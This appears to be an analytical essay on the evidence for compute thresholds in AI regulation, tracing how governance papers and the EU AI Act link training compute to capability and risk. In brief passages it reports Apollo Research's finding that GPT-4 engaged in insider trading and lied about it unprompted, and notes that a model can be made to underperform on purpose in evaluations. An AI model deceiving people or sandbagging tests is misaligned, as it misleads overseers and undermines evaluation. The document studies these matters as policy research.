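Researchers can check whether an ability improves smoothly, or forecast it, only if someone has chosen a task to test. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people can give a language model almost any input, so its developer may not know most of what it can do, even after training. They describe how players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities. To show how far untested uses can extend, the researchers also had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they believe nobody should give to a language model.

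A model's test results also depend on how the tester words the prompt. Berti and colleagues report an experiment in which models from four families did little better than guessing on 20 of 22 tasks unless the prompt included worked examples. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but Wei and colleagues credit a 2022 paper with finding that it could reason step by step without worked examples. Nobody had plotted a curve for that ability because nobody had known to look for it. The methods of Snell's team and of OpenAI would not have helped, since both require an existing test.

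## How governance papers turned scaling results into a case for compute

In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss makes models better at language tasks. They warned that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as one can't tell from smooth economic growth which technologies are behind it. Governance researchers later cited the paper for claims about capability anyway, and based claims about risk on those. The published case for compute thresholds is in only a handful of papers, so each claim can be traced to its source.

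### Compute as something to count

Researchers treated compute as a sign of progress before the scaling laws existed. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems and found that that of the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez chose compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data are difficult to track. They also thought the compute used to train a single model was the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are".

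Their data could not test that second idea, because the chart plots compute against date and has no measure of what the systems could do. Amodei and Hernandez wrote only that more compute "seems" to improve performance predictably in many areas, and they listed recent results that had needed little compute. Their policy advice was to start work on safety and misuse and, in a later addendum, to consider more funding for academic research, but they did not propose a compute threshold.

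Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 systems and found slower growth, with training compute doubling about every six months since 2010. For the very largest models, it doubled about every ten months, though that estimate rests on fewer than 20 models. The choice of estimate matters a lot for setting a threshold. The US threshold is ten times the EU's, and compute grows that much in 11 months at the 2018 rate, 20 months at a six-month doubling and 33 months at a ten-month doubling.

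In the introduction to the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues also write that researchers have shown a relationship between AI capabilities and scale, and that compute is "therefore" a quantifiable proxy for the progress of machine-learning research. They cite six works for the relationship. At least three of these, including Kaplan's and Hestness's, measured prediction error. A fourth is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that simple methods with more compute have historically beaten hand-designed ones. Sevilla and colleagues do not explain in this argument why lower prediction error would mean greater capability.

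This did little harm in a paper about the growth of a whole field, because the researchers never used compute to judge individual models, as a legal threshold does.

### Loss becomes capability

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the broadest case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In the introduction, they write that general performance "predictably improves" with more compute, citing Kaplan, Ganguli and Wei. They later cite Ganguli and Wei again to show that improvements on individual tasks can be "sudden and unexpected".

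The two statements are compatible if "general performance" means loss, or perhaps an average over many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues made both points, but Wei's paper is a strange source to cite for predictability, since it is about abilities that appeared without warning. Someone who read only the introduction would see just the reassuring claim that general performance is predictable.

Elsewhere, Sastry and colleagues write more bluntly that AI systems "consistently develop more sophisticated capabilities" as training compute increases. A footnote adds that scaling laws predict this, but those laws predict loss, not capabilities. The paper also cites Owen's 2024 study of benchmark scores for the claim that spending on compute has "reliably delivered capability improvements". That study is a better source because it compares compute with performance on tasks.

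They also reuse the kind of chart that Sevilla's team had made, which plots compute against release date. In the caption, they conclude from the growth in compute that the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute. This is probably true, but the chart doesn't show capability.

Sastry and colleagues write, without citing a source, that better model designs and training algorithms have steeper scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues had found that a better design lowered the scaling curve without making it steeper. If Sastry and colleagues were right, the gap between a skilled developer and a mediocre one would widen as compute grew, and training FLOP would be the least reliable measure of capability for the largest models.

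Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) shorten the argument further in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They write that recent advances in capability come largely from more training compute, and that this phenomenon is known as "scaling laws". Their sources include Kaplan and Hoffmann, who both fitted their laws to loss. Hoffmann's team did compare Chinchilla with Gopher on real tasks, but the two models had similar training compute, so the comparison mostly shows how much capability can vary at roughly the same level of compute.

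Despite this, Koessler and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than Sastry's team. They call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely.

### Heim and Koessler's chain

Heim and Koessler distinguish the steps most carefully. They state in a heading that training compute is "indicative of a model's loss, capabilities, and risks", then cite separate sources for each step.

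| Link | Their wording | Sources | What the sources offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | research has "identified correlations" | Kaplan, Hoffmann and three others | mainly experiments that measure loss |
| Loss to capability | improvements "tend to correlate" | the GPT-3 and Gopher papers, and Ganguli | task scores for models of different sizes |
| Capability to risk | more capable models "may pose greater risks" | one review article | support for one example, biased outputs that affect more people |

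The evidence for the second link comes mostly from families of models, each built by one developer, which are easier to compare. Applying a law requires comparing models from different developers, and Ruan and colleagues found that the same compute can produce different levels of capability across developers. Ganguli's paper is again cited as support, although much of it is about scores that changed abruptly. Heim and Koessler discuss these abrupt changes in their section on limitations, along with tasks on which larger models did worse.

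They conclude that compute is a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an "even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They list six advantages of compute and call its connection with risk the most important and perhaps the most controversial. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, had already disputed that connection.

The third link, between compute and risk, has the weakest support. Heim and Koessler cite Sastry's paper, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and others on regulating frontier AI, and a law journal article by Pistillo and others that had not yet been published. Koessler and colleagues also cite Sastry and Anderljung. Sastry's team call compute a "good high-level proxy for risk" for general-purpose frontier systems and refer to an earlier section of their own paper, which covers the cost of compute, scaling laws and the greater impact of widely used models but has no data on harm.

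So these citations lead back to an argument. It is reasonable, since a model that can do more can generally be misused for more, but the number of citations makes it look better tested than it is. The papers also aren't independent of each other. Heim co-wrote four of them, including the 2022 trend study and Pistillo's article, Anderljung co-wrote three, and Koessler two.

Pistillo's 2025 article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, distinguishes loss from capabilities but still relies on scaling laws to connect compute with capability. It describes the link between loss and capability more accurately than Sastry's introduction does, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for that link.

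Later papers vary a lot in how much of this caution they keep. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 white paper, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls compute a "reasonable proxy for AI capabilities" on the grounds that it is easy to quantify and detect, that suppliers can withhold it, and that few companies make the chips. Those are reasons why compute is convenient to regulate, but they have no bearing on whether it tracks capability.

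### The practical reasons

Most of the positive case for using compute is practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that tying rules directly to capabilities would make more sense, but that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it. Governments use compute because they need to decide before then.

Heim and Koessler's strongest practical point is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so they plan it carefully. A regulator can therefore use the estimate to require precautions during the run itself, such as security against theft of the model, while tests of the finished model would come too late for this.

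Heim and Koessler also make the practical argument that compute is hard to game, which depends on the evidence that compute tracks capability. If the connection is loose, a developer can stay below the threshold and lose very little capability. Heim and Koessler limit the claim to a fixed model design and training algorithm. They regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. That seems fair to developers, but a regulator would still miss a capable model that better algorithms had kept below the threshold.

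Sastry and colleagues give four practical reasons of their own, and these mainly concern chips:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, so it is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy published data or algorithms.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
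- **Supply chain concentration.** In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips.

These are good reasons to think that a government could find or restrict the hardware for a large training run, but only quantifiability helps much with measuring a particular model. Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring hardware and measuring models by their training compute serve different purposes, and that the methods for measuring models this way are not fully standardised. Someone could accept their whole case for controlling chips and still think FLOP is a poor way to choose which models to test.

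Outside checks on training compute are also possible but mostly not yet in place. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model. When a developer trains in its own data centre, no outside company has that record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules, including the EU's, rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

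### What if the correlation is weak?

Heim and Koessler write that a compute threshold for a particular field "only makes sense if there is a strong relationship" between compute and risk. They doubt that specialised biology models, such as those that predict protein structures, meet this standard. Researchers have published little on scaling laws for such models, and data quality matters more. Training them also takes about a hundredth of the compute, so a threshold low enough to cover them would affect many more developers.

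For general-purpose models, however, Heim and Koessler rate the correlation between compute and risk as only "medium". Their standard would count against the general thresholds too if read literally, so it is more sensible to read it as requiring a relationship strong enough for a first filter, which is the use they have in mind.

An invented example gives some idea of how strong that is. Suppose that there are 1,000 models and a regulator examines the 50 with the most training compute, hoping to find the 20 most dangerous. If the logarithm of compute and the level of danger both follow bell curves, the regulator can expect roughly these results:

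| Correlation between compute and danger | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Other models examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 18 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 7 | 37 |

If training compute did not correlate with capability, using it to filter models would be no better than choosing them at random, even if compute were cheap to measure, available early and easy to check. These practical advantages matter once there is some correlation, because they then help a regulator choose between imperfect measures.

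At a correlation of 0.5, the filter finds six times as many dangerous models as chance would, but still misses most of them. If the regulator lowered the threshold to examine 200 models instead of 50, it would find about 13 of the 20 dangerous ones, as many as the stricter filter finds at a correlation of 0.8. But this would take four times as much work and bring in smaller developers, whom a high threshold would spare. A weaker correlation makes it harder to spare them while still finding most of the dangerous models.

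Nobody has measured danger in a way that would show which row is closest to reality. The case for using compute is easier to defend if the regulator only wants to know who is building the most advanced models. Sastry and colleagues point out that, as long as scaling keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably come from the few developers that can afford the most compute. Compute can therefore help identify those developers even if it doesn't measure danger, though the regulator still has to find out what their models can do.

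### Why not use something else?

Heim and Koessler compared compute with ten other measures. These are some of their ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | low to medium | high | medium | yes |
| Training compute | medium | high | high | yes |
| Loss | medium to high | medium to high | high | no |
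| Capability evaluations | medium to high | medium | low to medium | no |
| Effective compute | medium to high | medium | medium | no |
| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | no |
| Risk estimates | high | low | medium | yes |

Training compute rates higher than the alternatives on convenience, but lower than several of them on what regulators care about. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they call a first pass, and they say many of the points still need empirical work.

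Capability evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, are the most obvious alternative. They come too late to affect training, and they can't easily show that a model lacks an ability, because a slightly different prompt may bring it out. Developers can choose flattering tests or have a model underperform on purpose. Outsiders also need more access to check the results. Heim and Koessler made this assessment in 2024, about a year after the first paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, so it may be more outdated than the rest of the table.

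Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms by expressing a model's performance as the training compute an older method would have needed to match it. If a new method reaches a certain loss with 10^25 FLOP and the old one would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure depends on how performance is measured, and researchers haven't agreed on a measure. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could eventually become something like "GDP per capita" for AI, but for now they recommend it only for companies' internal use.

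Loss does surprisingly well in the table. It is harder to manipulate than a test score and a more direct measure of capability than compute. But a regulator could not measure it before the training run. The losses of two companies' models are also comparable only if someone measures them on the same text, and even then the choice of text can change which model ranks higher.

The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use, and EU law already singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But counting users doesn't help with a model that someone steals before release or that causes harm inside the company that built it.

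Heim and Koessler reject parameter count as a metric partly because training compute already reflects it. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, they argue, the number of parameters can be inferred from the compute figure. But some developers train small models on more data than is compute-optimal, which weakens this argument. Their other objections are more convincing. A mixture-of-experts design can add parameters without adding much capability, and developers can remove parameters after training without losing much.

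Direct estimates of risk would be ideal if anyone could make them reliably. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries use them. Under US aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have little historical data and a huge range of possible accidents and misuses to consider. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk estimates to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safety measures, with compute as the filter for which models to test.

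Heim and Koessler expect that combining compute with other measures will become more useful if scaling laws weaken. Adding evaluations would help to catch the most capable models, and adding user numbers would help to catch the most widely used ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) still describes compute thresholds as a useful way to screen models at the training stage, but notes that existing thresholds impose no duties based on the compute a model uses after training.

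## How unpredictable abilities became a reason for cautious triggers

Governance researchers had a second argument for compute thresholds, based on what scaling laws can't predict. They reasoned that if nobody can foresee what a larger model will be able to do, oversight should begin before anyone knows. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest version of this argument about three months before Executive Order 14110. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, though not all of them necessarily endorse every claim.

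"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defines frontier AI models as highly capable general models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks. The word "could" matters because they didn't think any model in use in 2023 had such abilities, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might.

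### Two kinds of surprise

One of the two things Anderljung and colleagues call the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" is that an ability can improve suddenly as models grow, even while loss falls smoothly. Their examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, none of which is dangerous. Three of the four sources they cite for this are by Wei (a 2022 paper and two blog posts), and the fourth is an overview by the researcher Samuel Bowman. An appendix also cites Ganguli's paper and the Stanford critique of emergence.

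A model may also have an ability that nobody has noticed. Users often find these abilities after release, by asking the model to reason step by step, connecting it to tools such as search engines, or fine-tuning it. *Frontier AI Regulation* also mentions a user who found a string of letters that made GPT-3 malfunction, years after its release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds an example closer to real harm. In November 2023, about eight months after GPT-4 came out, the testing group Apollo Research showed that GPT-4 could engage in insider trading and then lie about it, without anyone telling it to do either.

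### From surprise to a compute trigger

The argument as a whole goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can forecast a model's average performance, but not all of its particular abilities.
2. Some of those abilities could cause severe harm.
3. Once a model is available, its developer may be unable to stop other people from copying or reproducing it.
4. So developers should test for dangerous abilities before release, and take some precautions before training.
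5. A regulator therefore needs a trigger that it can apply before training, and compute is one.
6. The trigger should be at or just beyond the largest models that people have already studied.

Good evidence for the third step already existed in 2023. Meta gave approved researchers access to its Llama model that February, and within a week users had posted its parameters online. Anderljung and colleagues found that even when a developer kept a model on its own servers, others commonly matched or improved on it within one to two years.

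The second step was much more speculative, but a better example appeared in 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its skill at finding security flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. This is good evidence that a dangerous skill can arise without anyone aiming for it, but weaker evidence that nobody could have forecast it. Anthropic did find the skill before a general release.

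The fourth step depends on how likely a dangerous ability is. Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million, that a dangerous ability would cause $10 billion of damage, and that testing has a 50% chance of preventing that damage. Testing is then worth the money if the chance of such an ability is above 1 in 2,500, so the argument can hold even if the danger is unlikely. But nobody knows whether the real chance for a given model is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

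Critics focus on this uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because there are no past data to check the estimates against. They reject the precautionary principle and advise policymakers not to act on speculative estimates. Cohere, an AI developer, warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that thresholds could draw safety staff away from existing risks.

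I think Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against banning or delaying models than against testing them, since tests would supply some of the missing data. Similarly, Heim and Koessler want crude measures such as compute to trigger only fairly light duties, and they would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

Writing for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the philosopher Alex John London (2024) blames some of the alarm on the word "emergent". It can mean either that an ability was hard to predict or that a model has developed a new internal capacity, such as reasoning about biochemistry instead of repeating patterns from its training text. If an ability was just hard to predict, people can treat the problem as an ordinary risk and weigh each harm by its probability. With a new internal capacity, they may not be able to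 list what could happen, so some will try to avoid the worst outcome, however unlikely.

London warns that people who confuse the two meanings may take drastic measures without good evidence. The six steps above depend only on the first meaning, and for the most part the emergence results in *Frontier AI Regulation* support only that meaning.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

A "conservative" threshold can be a low one that covers many models, in case some of them are more dangerous than they look. It can also be one at the edge of experience, which covers only models larger than those people have studied and rises as these prove safe. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler described three possible positions:

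| Position of the threshold | Range at the time (FLOP) | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Above the largest existing models | 10^26 to 10^27 | new models may have abilities that nobody has seen before |
| Among the largest existing models | 10^25 to 10^26 | some of these models may already show warning signs |
| Below them | 10^24 to 10^25 | even smaller models may have abilities that nobody has found |

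*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the lowest threshold the most cautious, but says it may create unnecessary burdens. The number of models covered rises quickly as the threshold falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017. It considers a threshold below the frontier unwarranted for now because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

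Anderljung and colleagues mostly have the edge of experience in mind. They make no firm recommendation, but discuss three ways to define the models that a law should cover:

- models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, which they thought would cost around $100 million or more;
- models likely to be more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous abilities;
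- models trained with more compute than any system already in use, which some of the authors preferred.

Under the first option, they suggest lowering the threshold over time as algorithms improve, as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. Under the second, the threshold would rise each time a more capable model passed its tests. Two cautious thresholds in the same paper could therefore move in opposite directions. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people learn more about the models, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

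Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability. A safety standard could measure a jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for better algorithms. If that model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 would be a fivefold jump. If algorithms had meanwhile become three times as efficient, the same run would count as a fifteenfold jump.

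The difficulty is deciding when a model is known to be safe. If dangerous abilities can stay hidden after release, as the argument assumes, passing a test is weak evidence of safety. Anderljung and colleagues suggest monitoring models for perhaps 12 months if no danger has been discovered but a lot of uncertainty remains. In that time, the largest training runs would grow fivefold at the rate Epoch AI estimates. A threshold that rose only after such a wait would fall behind the frontier and cover more and more models.

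A fixed threshold falls behind even faster. 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier in mid-2024, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Legislators who set a threshold at the largest training runs so far and never raise it will end up with a lower threshold than they intended, relative to the frontier.

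Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute. This would keep up with the frontier but would also rise even after a test had found something dangerous.

### Why use compute if it can't predict abilities?

The argument seems contradictory because it begins with the claim that nobody can predict particular abilities from scale, then uses scale to decide which models to worry about. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes this apparent contradiction harder to ignore. It states that compute "empirically correlates with breadth and depth of capabilities" and cites an appendix as evidence. The appendix contains a chart of compute over time, Kaplan's loss curves and a reference to a review of scaling research, but then states that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks.

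Training compute can be a useful trigger without predicting specific abilities, because it only has to show when a model has gone beyond what people have studied. A test pilot can't tell from an aircraft's speed which part will fail, but can tell when the flight has gone past anything tested before. Similarly, a regulator could expect more surprises from a model trained with ten times as much compute as any other, without knowing what they will be.

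This also answers part of an objection from Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. A threshold meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones would require such a change, but a threshold set at the limit of what people have tested so far does not.

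The argument for cautious compute triggers assumes that new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, argues that they do, because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The essay proposes a threshold above GPT-4 and below the expected size of GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous abilities, and regulators would raise the threshold if the tests found none. Without such a filter, Transformer argues, developers would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that almost certainly aren't dangerous, which would hurt startups most.

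The essay is about "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that people already fear but that models don't yet have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. This argument is narrower than the one from 2023 because it assumes that regulators know what to look for but not when it will appear. That makes the tests easier to design, but it gives no protection against an ability nobody has thought of.

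The main weakness of a compute trigger is that models can surpass known-safe ones without more compute. Anderljung and colleagues admit that a model trained with less compute than a known-safe one may still be riskier if it uses a better algorithm or better data. Wei's list of emergent abilities includes tasks that a smaller PaLM model could do but GPT-3 could not, even though GPT-3 was trained with more compute. A regulator would therefore have to work out which differences in algorithms and data matter, using information that developers prefer to keep secret.

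Improvements after pretraining cause the same problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports estimates that current methods can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times would. It also describes MegaSyn, a specialised program for designing drugs. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons.

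*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains why many people are likely to look for new abilities below the compute threshold. Most startups, academics and Chinese companies have limited compute, so they have a strong reason to get more out of it.

One partial remedy is to attach some duties to smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues worry that a developer could release a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further. They suggest minimal rules for openly released models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those rules would start at 10^25 or 10^24. This would cover some models that have unexpected abilities despite falling below the threshold, but it would bring back part of the burden that a high threshold was meant to avoid. Transformer suggests also covering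 models that match the abilities of those above the threshold, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge".

### What follows if abilities improve smoothly

Schaeffer took reassurance from the Stanford finding that many jumps come from the choice of metric. He says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if human-level AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI, went further in a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He expects harmful abilities, including deception, to grow gradually and leave "plenty of time" to spot problems, as long as people keep testing and monitoring their systems.

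Anderljung and colleagues had already replied that the outcomes that matter are often all or nothing, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody may know in advance which smooth measure will predict them. Suppose two models are asked for 12 × 4, which is 48. One answers 50, and the other divides and answers 3. The first answer is closer in value, but the second model may have made only one mistake, choosing the wrong operation. Giving partial credit for closeness would rank the models differently from giving it for making fewer mistakes, and the two methods could lead to different forecasts.

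If Schaeffer is right, the argument from surprise is weaker for dangers that people already know about. A developer with a good partial-credit test of a skill such as laboratory work could watch the score rise from one model to the next and estimate when models would become dangerous. A regulator could then base some duties on that score and rely less on compute. This would weaken Transformer's version of the argument more than the original, because the main uncertainty in Transformer's version is about timing.

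Smooth curves don't help predict an ability that nobody is measuring. Ng's condition that people keep testing is also close to what Anderljung and colleagues want. They disagree mostly about whether companies will test enough without a law.

Mythos's skills were discovered before its general release, which fits Ng's view fairly well, but the people who see a danger coming may all work for the developer. Hashim's later Transformer article, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, collects reactions to the 30-day review period in President Trump's AI executive order. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator, called it a "reasonable compromise" but pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, was "fairly confident" that the order was a mistake. If the danger begins with internal use, as Kasten's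 remark suggests, a review tied to public release may start too late. A compute trigger could require notice before training begins.

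## What the EU AI Act says about compute and capability

The EU AI Act requires a developer who knows that a general-purpose model will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute to notify the European Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training begins. The Act's legal test is the model's capability, but exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the model meets that test. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

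### The test and the presumption

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Of these provisions, only Article 51(2) mentions compute: a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The official wording is on the European Commission's *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Recital 111* pages.

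In practice, the presumption of high-impact capabilities depends mainly on training compute. The European Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission explained that without such an act, the presumption applies only if a model crosses the compute threshold or is a heavily modified version of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A model that matched the best in the world after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training would still meet the legal definition, but it would not cross any numerical threshold that would bring it to the Commission's attention.

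The definition is also relative, because the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. The Act therefore relies only on a correlation between compute and capability among current models, provided that the Commission keeps updating the compute threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Recital 111 contains the Act's version of the scaling argument. It describes cumulative compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" under "the state of the art at the time of entry into force". This wording limits the claim to 2024 and leaves room for other measures. The recital links compute directly to capability without mentioning loss, which is what the scaling laws predict, and it cites no research.

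Legislators later set a much higher standard, saying that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute is not a strong predictor of risk, or of capability when the models being compared are close to the threshold.

### Contesting the presumption

When notifying the Commission of a model over the threshold, a developer can argue under Article 52(2) that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

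The most direct argument against the presumption is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, and mentions forecasts "based on scaling analyses". Developers can therefore use scaling laws to rebut the presumption, which is itself based on scaling laws. This is hard for a developer who gives notice before training, because forecasts of performance on single tasks are unreliable.

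The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with its design, data and expected use of tools. It won't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class, because a very capable model remains very capable after it has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can instead use the safeguards to meet the duties.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend those duties. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

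The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few challenges to succeed. That was reasonable when 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier. By mid-2026, the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was more than 30 times the size of a run that took 1.5 × 10^25. The developer of the smaller model could fairly argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and so could many other developers. If the threshold doesn't change, successful challenges could become the norm.

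The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Training compute is one of several criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*. Others include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. The Commission may also infer training compute from other figures, such as the estimated cost of training. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and the tools the model can use.

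Designation lets the Act cover capable models that took little compute to train, but only if someone notices them. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it gives new reasons.

### Where 10^25 came from

The public record of the 2023 negotiations is mostly lobbying papers, press reports and law firms' summaries. Spain held the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and negotiated with the European Parliament and the Commission. On 17 October it circulated possible compromises on foundation models, according to Euractiv. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and others, describes a proposal with three tiers. All foundation models would face transparency rules, "very capable" ones would face more, and the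 third tier was for general-purpose systems "at scale".

Compute was already one of the options for drawing these lines. Google argued against using compute, the amount of training data or the number of users in a lobbying paper that month, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), and recommended performance benchmarks instead. It accepted that scale and capability increased together, but only when the model's design, training algorithm and dataset stayed the same. The paper links to the Chinchilla study, so someone in the negotiations did cite that research, though while opposing a FLOP threshold.

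Google's point about design and data was sound, and later studies of models from different developers support it. Its argument about safety was weaker. Google said that if two models were trained with equal compute, one carefully tested and one not, the first would be safer. This shows that compute doesn't measure safeguards, but the tier was meant to identify very capable models. Google also admitted that benchmarks for this purpose were not yet "commonly established", so negotiators could not simply have written one into the law.

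Another alternative came from EU rules for online platforms, which put heavier duties on the largest services. In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, the think tank Bruegel proposed a special class of "systemic" foundation models. It reasoned that large developers can better afford compliance and that a small firm with few customers would do less damage.

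On 7 November 2023, Spain proposed that the Commission supervise foundation models and that "high-impact" ones undergo adversarial testing, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, opposed this and favoured self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission then proposed a weaker text that kept the tiered approach. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, reported that the Council was still divided and the Parliament was insisting on binding requirements. The negotiators reached a deal a week later. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding the part on foundation models.

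None of these documents shows who proposed 10^25 or how they arrived at it. Even Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's research service, say only that the figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The Commission gives the same purpose in its December 2024 Q&A and adds that "a handful of companies" were developing such models.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP fits that definition better than 10^26 would have. The US executive order of October 2023 had used 10^26, which was above any model known at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lower threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in the week of the deal. At 10^26, the Act would have presumed high-impact capabilities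 in none of the most advanced models. This explanation is an inference from the Act's wording and the models of the time, and the negotiators did not put it on record.

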